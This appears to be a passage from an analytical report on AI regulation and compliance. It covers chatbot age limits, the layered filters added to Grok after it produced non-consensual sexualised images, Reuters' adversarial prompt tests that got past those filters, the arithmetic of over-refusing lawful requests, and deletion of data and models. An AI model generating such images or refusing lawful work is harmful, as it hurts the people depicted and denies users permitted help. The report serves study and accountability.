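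Waiting for other states to settle the question is risky. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts twelve states that had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age checks to satisfy California and Colorado, so money spent on age checks is less likely to be wasted than money spent fitting a model to one state's list.

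### Privacy and speech

The strongest privacy objection is that millions of adults whom the law does not consider at risk must prove their age to a company or its contractor to keep a chatbot that remembers them or speaks as a friend. Legislators responded with the rules on deletion and on methods that need no ID. These rules reduce the privacy risk only if contractors follow them, and the Discord breach involved images that a contractor held for appeals. Adults can also refuse the check and use the restricted version.

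The Business Council adds that pupils from poorer homes, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would suffer if companies withdrew their tools. The law allows AI tutors that lack the twelve features, but companies may withdraw them anyway, as the Chinese companies did with tools that China's rules exempted.

Supporters reply that the harm is grave enough to justify the drawbacks. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, pointed to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family attributes his suicide to conversations with ChatGPT. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The survey shows that the restrictions would affect many teenagers,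 but it does not measure how many of them came to harm.

The speech objection is that the state is dictating how a chatbot may talk. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Vague limits on speech are a problem in American constitutional law because they lead cautious speakers to avoid lawful speech too. Supporters can answer that the law regulates product design. In May 2025, a federal judge in a lawsuit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

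Past decisions suggest that courts will treat the clauses differently. The US Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic sites in 2025, which supports the clause on sexual content. In 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because a state cannot create new kinds of forbidden speech just for children. The clauses on flattery and opinions look more like the video game ban. The New York law allows a court to strike out one clause and keep the others, so flattery and opinions, the hardest features to remove, are also the most likely to become lawful again. If they do, a company that removed them with a system prompt could restore them in hours, while one that trained a separate model for minors would have lost months of work.

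## Filtering what a general model produces

New York denies certain features only to minors, but the EU's ban on nudification applies to users of all ages because it protects the person in the picture. The maker of a general assistant therefore has to block this one use of image editing while keeping image editing for everyone. The fastest way is to leave the model's weights unchanged and add instructions to the model, checks on each request and output, and limits on which accounts may use the tool. The best-documented case is Grok, whose maker added such controls under pressure in January 2026. Reporters, researchers and regulators have been checking them since.

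### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks an assistant to show her undressed. Companies build their systems differently and seldom publish the details, but a typical service would handle the request roughly as follows.

The service first checks the user's account to see whether they may edit images, which can depend on age, country or a paid subscription, and how many images they have already made that day. These database look-ups take very little computation and involve no judgement about the picture.

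Next, the request goes to a *classifier*, a program trained on labelled examples to sort things into categories. It checks whether the text suggests that the user wants nudity, whether the photograph shows a real person, and whether that person might be a child. Refusing at this point takes little compute because the image model has not yet run.

If the request passes, the language model receives it together with the system prompt. The model may refuse, or it may write a prompt for the image model. Its response depends on the system prompt, the user's request and its training, so an instruction never to undress real people makes such pictures rarer but does not guarantee that there will be none.

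The image model then draws the picture, and a second classifier inspects it before the user sees it. This check can ignore the wording of the request and look only at whether the picture shows intimate parts and whether the face matches the one in the uploaded photograph. It also catches nudes that the model produces by accident from harmless requests. The drawback is that the company still pays to generate the pictures it discards.

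After delivery, the service can keep a record of the request, let people report the image, and search its own site for similar ones. None of these steps can show whether the colleague agreed, so the company has to assume she did not.

The second classifier's task is easiest if the company blocks all nudity. But Grok's owner, Elon Musk, wrote in January that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones. Grok's filters therefore have to distinguish a real woman from an imaginary one.

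### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter's residual violations and over-removal are easy to calculate. If a service receives *N* requests, a share *b* of them banned, and its filter catches a share *c* of the banned ones and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, then

- banned images that pass = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*)
- lawful requests refused = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose a product receives 1 million requests a day, of which 0.5% are banned, and its filter catches 95% of the banned requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. The filter stops 4,750 of the 5,000 banned requests and lets 250 through. It also blocks 9,950 of the 995,000 lawful requests. About two in three blocked requests are therefore lawful, even though the filter allows 99% of lawful requests.

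The same filter gives very different results when banned requests are more common:

| Share of requests that are banned | Banned images that pass | Lawful requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 9,950 | 68% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

In an ordinary month, most of the people a company refuses are lawful users with a fair complaint, so the company has reason to loosen its filter. When thousands of users suddenly request the banned output, nearly every refusal is correct, and the company has reason to tighten the filter. A setting chosen in an ordinary month is therefore likely to be too loose during a surge in banned requests.

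Making a filter stricter can sharply increase the number of lawful requests it refuses. A classifier usually scores each request, and the company sets the score above which it refuses. Suppose a stricter setting caught 99% of banned requests but wrongly blocked 5% of the others. In the first example, 50 banned images would pass instead of 250, and the service would refuse 49,750 lawful requests instead of 9,950. That is 199 extra wrongful refusals for each extra banned image stopped. For images of child abuse, few people would think this too many. For images of adults this is less clear, since the refused requests may include surgeons' diagrams and swimwear catalogues. But a refused user can usually try another tool, while a person cannot recall a fake nude of themselves once it has spread.

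Checking both the request and the output catches more banned cases than either check alone. If each check catches 80% of banned cases and wrongly blocks 0.5% of lawful ones, together they catch 96% and wrongly block about 1%, provided their errors are unrelated. In practice, the two checks often miss the same cases, so the gain is smaller.

Account limits help against users who keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, a user who makes 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one banned image. Suspending the account after its third blocked request lowers that chance to about 14%. But the same rule would suspend about 8% of customers who make 100 lawful edits within the counting period, because the filter would wrongly block three of their requests.

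### What filters cost to run

The best published figures are for text and come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one checking what users ask and the other what the model answers, trained mainly to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Anthropic's chat service, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Some of those refusals may have been right, so 19 is an upper limit on the wrongful ones in that sample. At the same rate, a service handling 1 million requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

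Adding nearly a quarter to running costs is a lot for a company with thin margins. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced that increase by using two checks. A very cheap first check screens all traffic by reading signals from inside the model as it runs, and a heavier check examines only the exchanges that look suspicious. The new system cost about a fortieth as much to run as a single heavy check on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of live traffic.

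For example, if the first check uses 1% as much computing as the model, the second uses 25%, and the first passes 4% of exchanges to the second, the two checks together use an average of 1% + 4% × 25% = 2%. Running the second check on every exchange would use 25%.

These numbers don't apply directly to images. The computing share is probably lower, because an image model usually makes many passes to draw one image while a classifier can judge it in a single pass. The error rates are probably higher. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a weapon, but a lawful beach photograph and a banned image may differ only by a few square centimetres of cloth or by whether the person is real. An image filter that wrongly blocked 0.05% of lawful requests would be very good.

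### The January curbs on Grok

xAI, Musk's AI company, developed Grok. It now belongs to SpaceX and has the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. The most careful account of the product comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law. It distinguishes three ways to use Grok:

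| Way to use Grok | Operator | Who can see the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which replies to users in public threads on X | xAI | Everyone, by default |
| Grok on X, a chatbot inside the social network | X Corp. | The user, and anyone with the link |
| Grok's own app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone with the link |

From the spring of 2025, the @Grok account could edit pictures, and a new image model in July kept people's faces closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including ones other people had posted. Within days, users were asking Grok in public to undress strangers. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate,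 a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including over 23,000 of children. Both figures include images of people in bikinis, so they are much larger than the number of nudes.

The companies told the Canadian investigators that they began looking into the problem on 28 December. Their first public restriction came on 9 January, when X limited image editing to paying users. According to a timeline by Futurism, the tool still did the same things for those who paid, and the web version stayed free. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace, and fewer people will use a paid tool than a free one, but it does not restrict the content of the pictures.

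The rule on content came on 14 January, 17 days after the companies started investigating. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's X account would no longer let anyone, paying or not, in any country, alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok would also stop generating images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

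Images of people in minimal attire became a smaller share of Grok's output on X, but the announced rule may not be the main reason. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal attire in over half of them. By 13 and 14 January, the share in its sample was close to 10%, so most of the fall came before the announcement or on the same day. The paywall, earlier unannounced changes to the filters, and users losing interest could each explain part of it.

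### Reuters' tests

Reuters tested the chatbot just after the announcement. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, according to the agency's report in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and falsely told it that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed.

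Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts from Reuters reporters, or 82%. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Reuters then asked the companies for comment and ran a second round on 27 and 28 January, in which Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. If nothing had changed between the rounds, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the tests are weak evidence of improvement. The companies did not answer questions about whether they had changed anything.

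The reporters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Several large companies therefore already had controls in January 2026 that stopped these requests, which matters under a law that compares a provider's safeguards with the state of the art. The comparison also suggests that Grok's failures did not come from an unsolved technical problem. The prompts stated outright that the person had not consented, which is about the clearest signal a request check could get.

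The design of the tests limits what they can show. The reporters chose prompts to see whether the controls would fail, so the 82% failure rate applies to their list and is weak evidence of how often the controls fail on ordinary users' requests. They never asked for nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. An image of a colleague in a bikini is outside the EU's definition of a banned image, so the tests measure Grok against X's announced curbs more than against the law. They are also an imperfect test of those curbs, because the worldwide rule covered Grok's account on X, and the reporters were using the chatbot. The reporters sent no lawful requests for comparison, so a chatbot that refused to edit any photograph of a person would have had a perfect score.

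The way Grok refused requests was another weakness. Across both rounds, it failed to produce the image in 24 cases but told the user that the request was inappropriate in only seven. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or drew a different, apparently invented person. Outsiders then can't tell whether a filter blocked the request or the system malfunctioned, and a lawful user who was wrongly blocked can't tell that there is a decision to appeal.

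### Different limits at different entrances

AI Forensics found the same gap between the X account and the other versions. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that the group found that Grok's website and Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, did not apply the limits X had announced. The group also analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority.

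The first finding needs careful interpretation because conversations outside the public account are private by default, and the researchers probably saw only those that users had shared by link. Many of the pictures may also have shown invented adults, which xAI permits. The difference between the entrances is better supported because Reuters also reported it.

When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, the chatbot refused and said that users could not reliably get half-naked pictures of real people from it. A week later, Reuters reporters got sexualised pictures in two-thirds of their attempts. A chatbot's description of its own filters is poor evidence, because the model may be repeating its instructions or the news and generally cannot see the programs that check its output.

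The curbs may also have worked better for women than for men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* described the safeguards as flimsy. Six of Reuters' nine reporters were men. If Grok's filters recognised women more reliably, a group with more women would have got fewer images back. Reuters did not publish separate rates for men and women, so this is only a possibility.

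xAI's mistake, from an engineer's point of view, was to attach the strictest rule to one entrance. The public account was where everyone could see the harm, so restricting it relieved the pressure fastest. But a filter placed directly behind the image model would have covered the account, the chatbot and the app together. It would also have covered any product added later.

### Later checks

By June the problem had eased somewhat. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) summarises an investigation by *WIRED*, which went through hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos that users had made without the subjects' consent, some showing full nudity. The subjects included celebrities and a member of the US Congress. The companies removed the material after *WIRED* asked about it. Researchers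 told *WIRED* that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining that Grok had become too strict.

Both observations can be true. The links were public and the magazine was looking for failures, so its count doesn't show how often the filter fails. The falling number of images and users' frustration do suggest that the filter works some of the time. *WIRED* also tried the problematic prompts on other services. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another. This comparison was biased against Grok if the magazine had picked the prompts because Grok had accepted them. Gemini's mixed result also suggests that a service that refuses every prompt on one list may accept some on another.

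The Canadian regulator published its findings on 11 June. It accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards, and its news release mentions regular sweeps to find and remove the images. But it concluded that the companies had not shown the safeguards worked. They could supply only limited figures. X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in its own app.

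A company that cannot count its violations cannot prove that it has reduced them, which would be a problem under the EU ban because providers are expected to demonstrate the reduction. User reports are a poor substitute for a count because they depend on somebody seeing the picture, and a picture made in the app may never reach anyone who would object.

The regulator recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine until it could show that the safeguards worked. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, the company refused, and the regulator has no power to compel it. xAI did agree to send quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence of how well the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved.

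### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate consumer protection lawsuits against SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence. The cases therefore depend largely on what the companies told the public. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexualised images of people without their consent.

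Virginia alleges in its complaint that Grok's published system prompt told the model to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). If so, those instructions worked against whatever filters the company had. Virginia says that limiting access to paying users merely made the images profitable. It also alleges that X's January statements about the new curbs were misleading, because users could still make such images in the separate app and on the website.

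The company replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors", and said that it had tightened its protections promptly and reports offenders to the police. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Such lawsuits may deter some people, but they come after the harm. The companies had already told the Canadian regulator that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. The regulator disagreed, because the companies built the tool, host it and earn money from it.

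The possible penalties are hard to estimate. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives maximums of $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a separate violation, which could produce far fewer violations than counting images. SpaceX told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

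Both states are also seeking court orders against the alleged practices. Such an order could affect the product more than the penalties, depending on how precisely the judge specifies the changes. The cases also give other companies a reason to avoid overstating what their filters do. A provider that says it has blocked certain images, when its filter only makes them rarer, may be liable for that claim as well as for the images.

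### Grok since 2 December

The European Commission has been investigating X since 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which predates the EU ban and requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, published the day after the ban began, Vergnolle (2026) treats that case as unresolved and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. As of 5 December, nobody appears to have published a test of Grok done since the ban took effect, and the company does not appear to have announced any changes in response to it.

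The latest evidence is therefore from November. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states allege Grok can still make sexual images of people without their consent. Popular AI adds that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before filing. A filter that stops most attempts would produce such results, as would one that the company was adjusting from week to week.

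Whether Grok now breaks the ban depends on how often it still makes images of real people nude or in sexual acts, like those *WIRED* found in June. No outsider has measured that rate, and xAI told the Canadian regulator that it could not count such images in its own app. The quarterly reports xAI has promised Canada may provide the first usable figures.

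## Taking out data the product was built on

Filters like Grok's act on a model's output, so they do not help when a rule bans data that went into the model. A recommended rent looks the same whether or not the software used a competitor's confidential leases. To comply, the company has to remove the data and anything it made from it. Companies have had to do this with face measurements, children's records and rival landlords' prices, and other parts of the work were usually harder than deleting the files.

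### Four steps

Suppose a photo-storage company has to stop using the pictures of customers who never agreed to face recognition. It has to do four things:

1. Find every copy, including backups, engineers' test sets and files it gave to partners.
2. Find everything it derived from the pictures, such as training sets, models and *face templates* (lists of numbers that describe a face so that software can compare it with others).
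3. Delete or rebuild each of these.
4. Prove to the regulator that nothing is left.

The company also has to stop the scheduled jobs that copy new pictures into these places, or the banned data will be back the next morning.

A template describes one person, so an engineer can delete it without affecting anyone else's. But because a model blends what it learned from all its training pictures, the company has to retrain it without the banned pictures or discard it, unless unlearning proves good enough to replace retraining.

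### Facebook's face templates

On 2 November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in photos and videos, though no regulator had ordered it to. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Jerome Pesenti (2021), then vice president of AI at Facebook's newly renamed parent company, Meta, promised to delete over a billion people's face templates.

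Pesenti cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules, but the company also had legal reasons. The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* mentions a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their face measurements. Facebook settled that case for $650 million in 2021. Two years earlier, it had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, $5 billion over privacy violations that partly concerned face recognition. Deleting the templates limited future claims but did not settle old ones. Texas sued three months later, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion.

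Users who had opted in to the feature also lost it. Facebook stopped suggesting names for tags and telling people when they appeared in someone else's picture. Blind users lost the most, because the software that describes photos to them had been naming people in about 4% of pictures. It could still count the people in a photo but no longer identified them.

Facebook kept the photos. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford pointing out that the company also kept DeepFace, the model behind the system. With both, it could have remade the templates fairly easily at any time. If a processor computes one template in a hundredth of a second, 1,000 processors could work through ten photos each of a billion people in about 28 hours. Deleting the templates still protected users, since nobody can steal or subpoena a template that no longer exists.

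Meta returned to face matching in October 2024, when it began testing two tools. One compares the face in a suspected scam advert with a celebrity's own profile pictures, and the other lets people locked out of their accounts prove who they are with a video selfie. This was consistent with the 2021 announcement, in which Pesenti named account recovery and protection against impersonation as uses worth keeping. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. The new tools check one face against one claimed identity, so Meta no longer needs a permanent store of everyone's templates.

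### Orders to delete the model

The FTC has gone further than Facebook did and made companies delete models. In January 2021 it settled with Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever, after finding that the company had deceived customers about how it used their photos. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data of users who had not expressly consented, and any face recognition models developed with users' pictures.

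Another law firm, Skadden (2021), describes this as the first FTC order to delete AI models built on misused data. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the biometric data, so a model had to be deleted even if only a small share of its training pictures had been misused. In earlier settlements the FTC had let Google and Facebook keep such technology. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the change because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (quoted by the World Privacy Forum). A company that can keep the model loses very little by deleting the photos, since the training is already over.

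The order probably hurt Everalbum less than its wording implies. *FTC Orders AI Company to Delete its Model* (Higgins, 2021) noted that the Ever app had already closed. The business had turned to selling face recognition to other companies under the name Paravision, and its chief executive said it had already released a newer model trained without Ever users' data.

In March 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission, and destroy any algorithms derived from that data. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built on them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. The suppliers matter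 because a shop that buys face recognition rarely holds the model itself.

Outsiders know little about whether these companies obeyed, because the companies report to the FTC, which seldom publishes what they send. The best-documented recent deletion was by Clarifai, a face recognition company that was under no order to delete anything. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai about 3 million users' photos, with demographic data, against OkCupid's own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026. The settlement bars them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that the agency had no power to fine them for a first offence of this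 kind.

Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that on 16 April Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The certification covers only the photos, so the evidence that the models were deleted is Clarifai's statement to Trahan's office. After twelve years, the deletion may have cost Clarifai little, because face recognition had improved so much that a model from that period would have had few customers.

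None of these orders applied to a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. New York's chatbot law, which also lets courts order the destruction of algorithms, may lead to the first such case. A rule that required destroying a model trained on any improperly obtained data would be far harsher for a large model than for Everalbum's, because almost any very large collection of web pages contains something the collector should not have.

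### RealPage and rivals' rents

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for big apartment buildings. Two of its products, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases and renewal offers. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued, arguing that landlords who let one program set prices from their pooled data were no longer really competing. The parties filed a settlement on 24 November 2025.

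RealPage used the data in training and at runtime, and the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) treats these uses differently. In training, RealPage fits its models to past leases so that they can predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew. At runtime, the software applies those models to one building and produces a price.

| Part of the software | New rule | Main exceptions |
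|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Only the landlord's own data and public data | A building with too little history may borrow data from another metropolitan area; some surveys from before 30 September 2024 |
| Training | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | None |
| Rents used in training | Banned | One model that predicts renewals |
| Location in training | No finer than a state for the three current models, and nationwide for new ones | None |
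| Limits on price changes | The same percentage up and down, which each landlord chooses | None |

RealPage must retrain any models that do not meet the settlement's terms, but it does not have to delete them. The settlement is milder than the Everalbum order because a landlord can learn little from an old lease about what a rival will charge next month, whereas the passage of time does not fix the lack of consent for a photo.

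Removing the data would not have been enough, because RealPage had also written rules that pushed prices up. According to the complaint, the software never recommended a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data but could go above a similar ceiling. If the floor was $1,900, the ceiling was $2,100, and the software could exceed the ceiling by 5%, it could recommend up to $2,205 but never less than $1,900. Under the new terms, it must also be able to go 5% below the floor, to $1,805. RealPage may also no longer use competitors' confidential data to set either limit.

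In 2024, before the settlement, RealPage gave customers the option of leaving non-public data out of the rent calculation. According to Common Dreams, the company claimed that the deal blessed its "prior and planned product changes". RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the deal a sham because landlords can also fix prices with public data.

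Whether renters gain depends on how much the recommendations change. The Justice Department's appointed monitor will check RealPage's use of data, its product features and its meetings with landlords, but the monitor's listed duties do not include comparing rents before and after. The clearest test would be to run the old and new versions of the software on the same apartments. The change may be modest for an established building, because the software can still use that building's own history, public asking rents and patterns learned from rivals' older leases. Recommendations should change the most for buildings that used to be at the floor.

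Earlier claims about the software do not answer the question either. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. A lawyer for RealPage said that its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments. Neither claim comes with a comparison group, and both concern the old version.

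The RealPage settlement has much stronger provisions for verifying compliance than the FTC cases. The monitor reports annually for three years, and the department can extend that term by 18 months. Officials can ask how RealPage trains its software and can inspect the code. RealPage also agreed to obey the terms while the court considered them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, RealPage's pricing advisers had 60 days to stop passing on other landlords' confidential data.

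### Why tracing costs so much

RealPage knew what data fed its three main models, but a company with thousands of products may not know what feeds each of them. In April 2022, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*, published a leaked document that Facebook privacy engineers had written the year before. The engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink that the company had, in effect, poured into a lake.

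The engineers wrote that "we do not have an adequate level of control and explainability" over how Facebook's systems used data, in a passage quoted by Information Age. Facebook therefore could not confidently promise regulators that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. A spokesperson told reporters that it was inaccurate to conclude from the document that Facebook was failing to comply with privacy rules, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The reply is fair, because a company can obey a rule without being able to prove it, but a ban on an input also requires proof.

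The number of places to check grows quickly. If one table feeds three others, each of those feeds three more, and so on for five steps, the company has 363 derived tables to examine. Starting near the source saves work, because an engineer who finds that one of the first three never received the banned column can also rule out the 120 tables derived from it.

Meta has since published several accounts of Privacy Aware Infrastructure, which it built to solve this. They are from its engineering blog, so they describe successes in more detail than failures, and they omit the financial cost. Meta (2025) explains data lineage using an example from Facebook Dating, where users can enter their religion. Meta had first listed its data stores and recorded and labelled the fields in each, which took multiple years across millions of tables, models and other items.

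Software then looks for flows between them. One program analyzes the code without running it to find where data could go. Another samples real requests and compares what went in with what came out. If a user enters "Buddhist" and the same word appears in a log, the match is strong evidence of a flow. If the log contains only a count of religions, the words don't match, so a person has to check. To connect data to AI, the software reads each training job's settings, which list the tables used to train the model.

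After a company uses lineage to find the data, it still has to prevent its misuse. Meta does this with Policy Zones, which label restricted data and block programs from using it for forbidden purposes. Anything a program makes from the data, including a trained model, inherits the label. According to Meta (2025), a training job in a protected zone starts only if its purpose is allowed for every dataset it uses. The company can then look up which model versions came from a given table instead of investigating.

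The system has to run constantly. Meta (2025) reports that, in the data warehouse alone, it covers millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. It can also restrict data unnecessarily, because a table may inherit the label without containing any labelled data. Engineers then have to follow a controlled procedure to remove the label. The software cannot trace data through some programs, so Meta still keeps their data in separate stores.

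The work is large even with these tools. Meta (2024) says that a complex requirement may take hundreds or thousands of engineers to implement and audit, and that fitting the controls into its main systems took years. The first version slowed those systems so much that Meta had to make the checks ten times more efficient. A Meta employee later gave a whole conference talk on early versions of Policy Zones that had not worked (Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*). A company with a few dozen tables could do the same work with a spreadsheet, though Meta's engineers found that unworkable for billions of lines of changing code.

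### When the model itself has to change in Europe

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people rights over data about them, and those rights can extend to a model. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's national data protection authorities, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A model that has memorised people's details fails this test, so the GDPR still applies to it.

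If a company trained such a model unlawfully and now runs it, the authority decides case by case what has to change. It can fine the company or have it erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model. The authority has to weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. It may accept retraining instead of deletion. An unlawfully trained model is therefore less likely to be deleted in Europe than under an FTC order like Everalbum's.

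A business that runs a model built by someone else is also supposed to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for example by finding out whether a court or an authority has already ruled against it. The check should be more thorough when the business's use is riskier.

The board is more lenient when a model really is anonymous. Running it no longer involves personal data, so the unlawful training should not affect whether the company may keep running it. A company could therefore collect photos illegally, train on them, show that the model is anonymous and keep the commercial benefit, although it could still be fined for the collection. Chopra's reasoning leads to the opposite result because he wanted to take away the profit from deceiving people, whereas the GDPR's purpose is to protect their data.

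In July 2026 the board conceded in draft guidelines that a company cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model (EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026)). It mostly advises companies to collect less, for instance by skipping sites that children use and filtering out phone numbers, but this does little for people whose details are already in a model. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praised the board's candour about these limits, though its title also includes the critical phrase "GDPR orthodoxy".

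France's regulator, the CNIL, has given more practical advice. According to PPC Land, it allows a company to handle many people's requests at once by retraining periodically. The company has to give its users the updated model, and can require them by contract to use only current versions. If retraining would be disproportionate, the company can put strong filters on the output instead. The CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of names, which makes sense because blocking a name like John Martin would affect everyone who has it.

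Open-weight models need another kind of tracing because other developers build new models from them. The CNIL offers a tool called Genmod that shows a model's ancestors and descendants. Someone who finds personal data in one model can use Genmod to look for it in the others, but the tool cannot force their owners to act.

How long a person waits under this advice depends on whether the company retrains its base model or only fine-tunes it. If it retrained from scratch every six months, the average wait would be three months. But most updates to commercial models fine-tune the same base model, and what a model retains about people comes largely from the base. OpenAI returned to Italy in 2023 without correcting what its model had learned about people. Someone who objects today may have to rely on a filter until the company trains its next base model.

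## Removing an ability from a trained model

A banned ability may not be stored in a separate file that engineers can delete, and erasing the training data does not change a model that has already been trained. Filters can catch many banned outputs, but engineers have to change the weights if the rule forbids the ability itself or if other people can download the model. They can train the model to refuse, try to make it unlearn the ability, or train a new model that never learns it. Refusal training is the cheapest option, and retraining is by far the most expensive.

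### Training a model to refuse

Engineers first pair each request that the model should decline with an approved reply. They then pair similar but lawful requests, such as a surgeon's question about anatomy, with helpful answers, so that the model also learns when not to refuse.

Fine-tuning then makes the approved replies more probable. A language model writes a reply roughly one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word. The *loss* on each word of an approved reply is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word and ln is the natural logarithm. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if *p* is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss on the examples.

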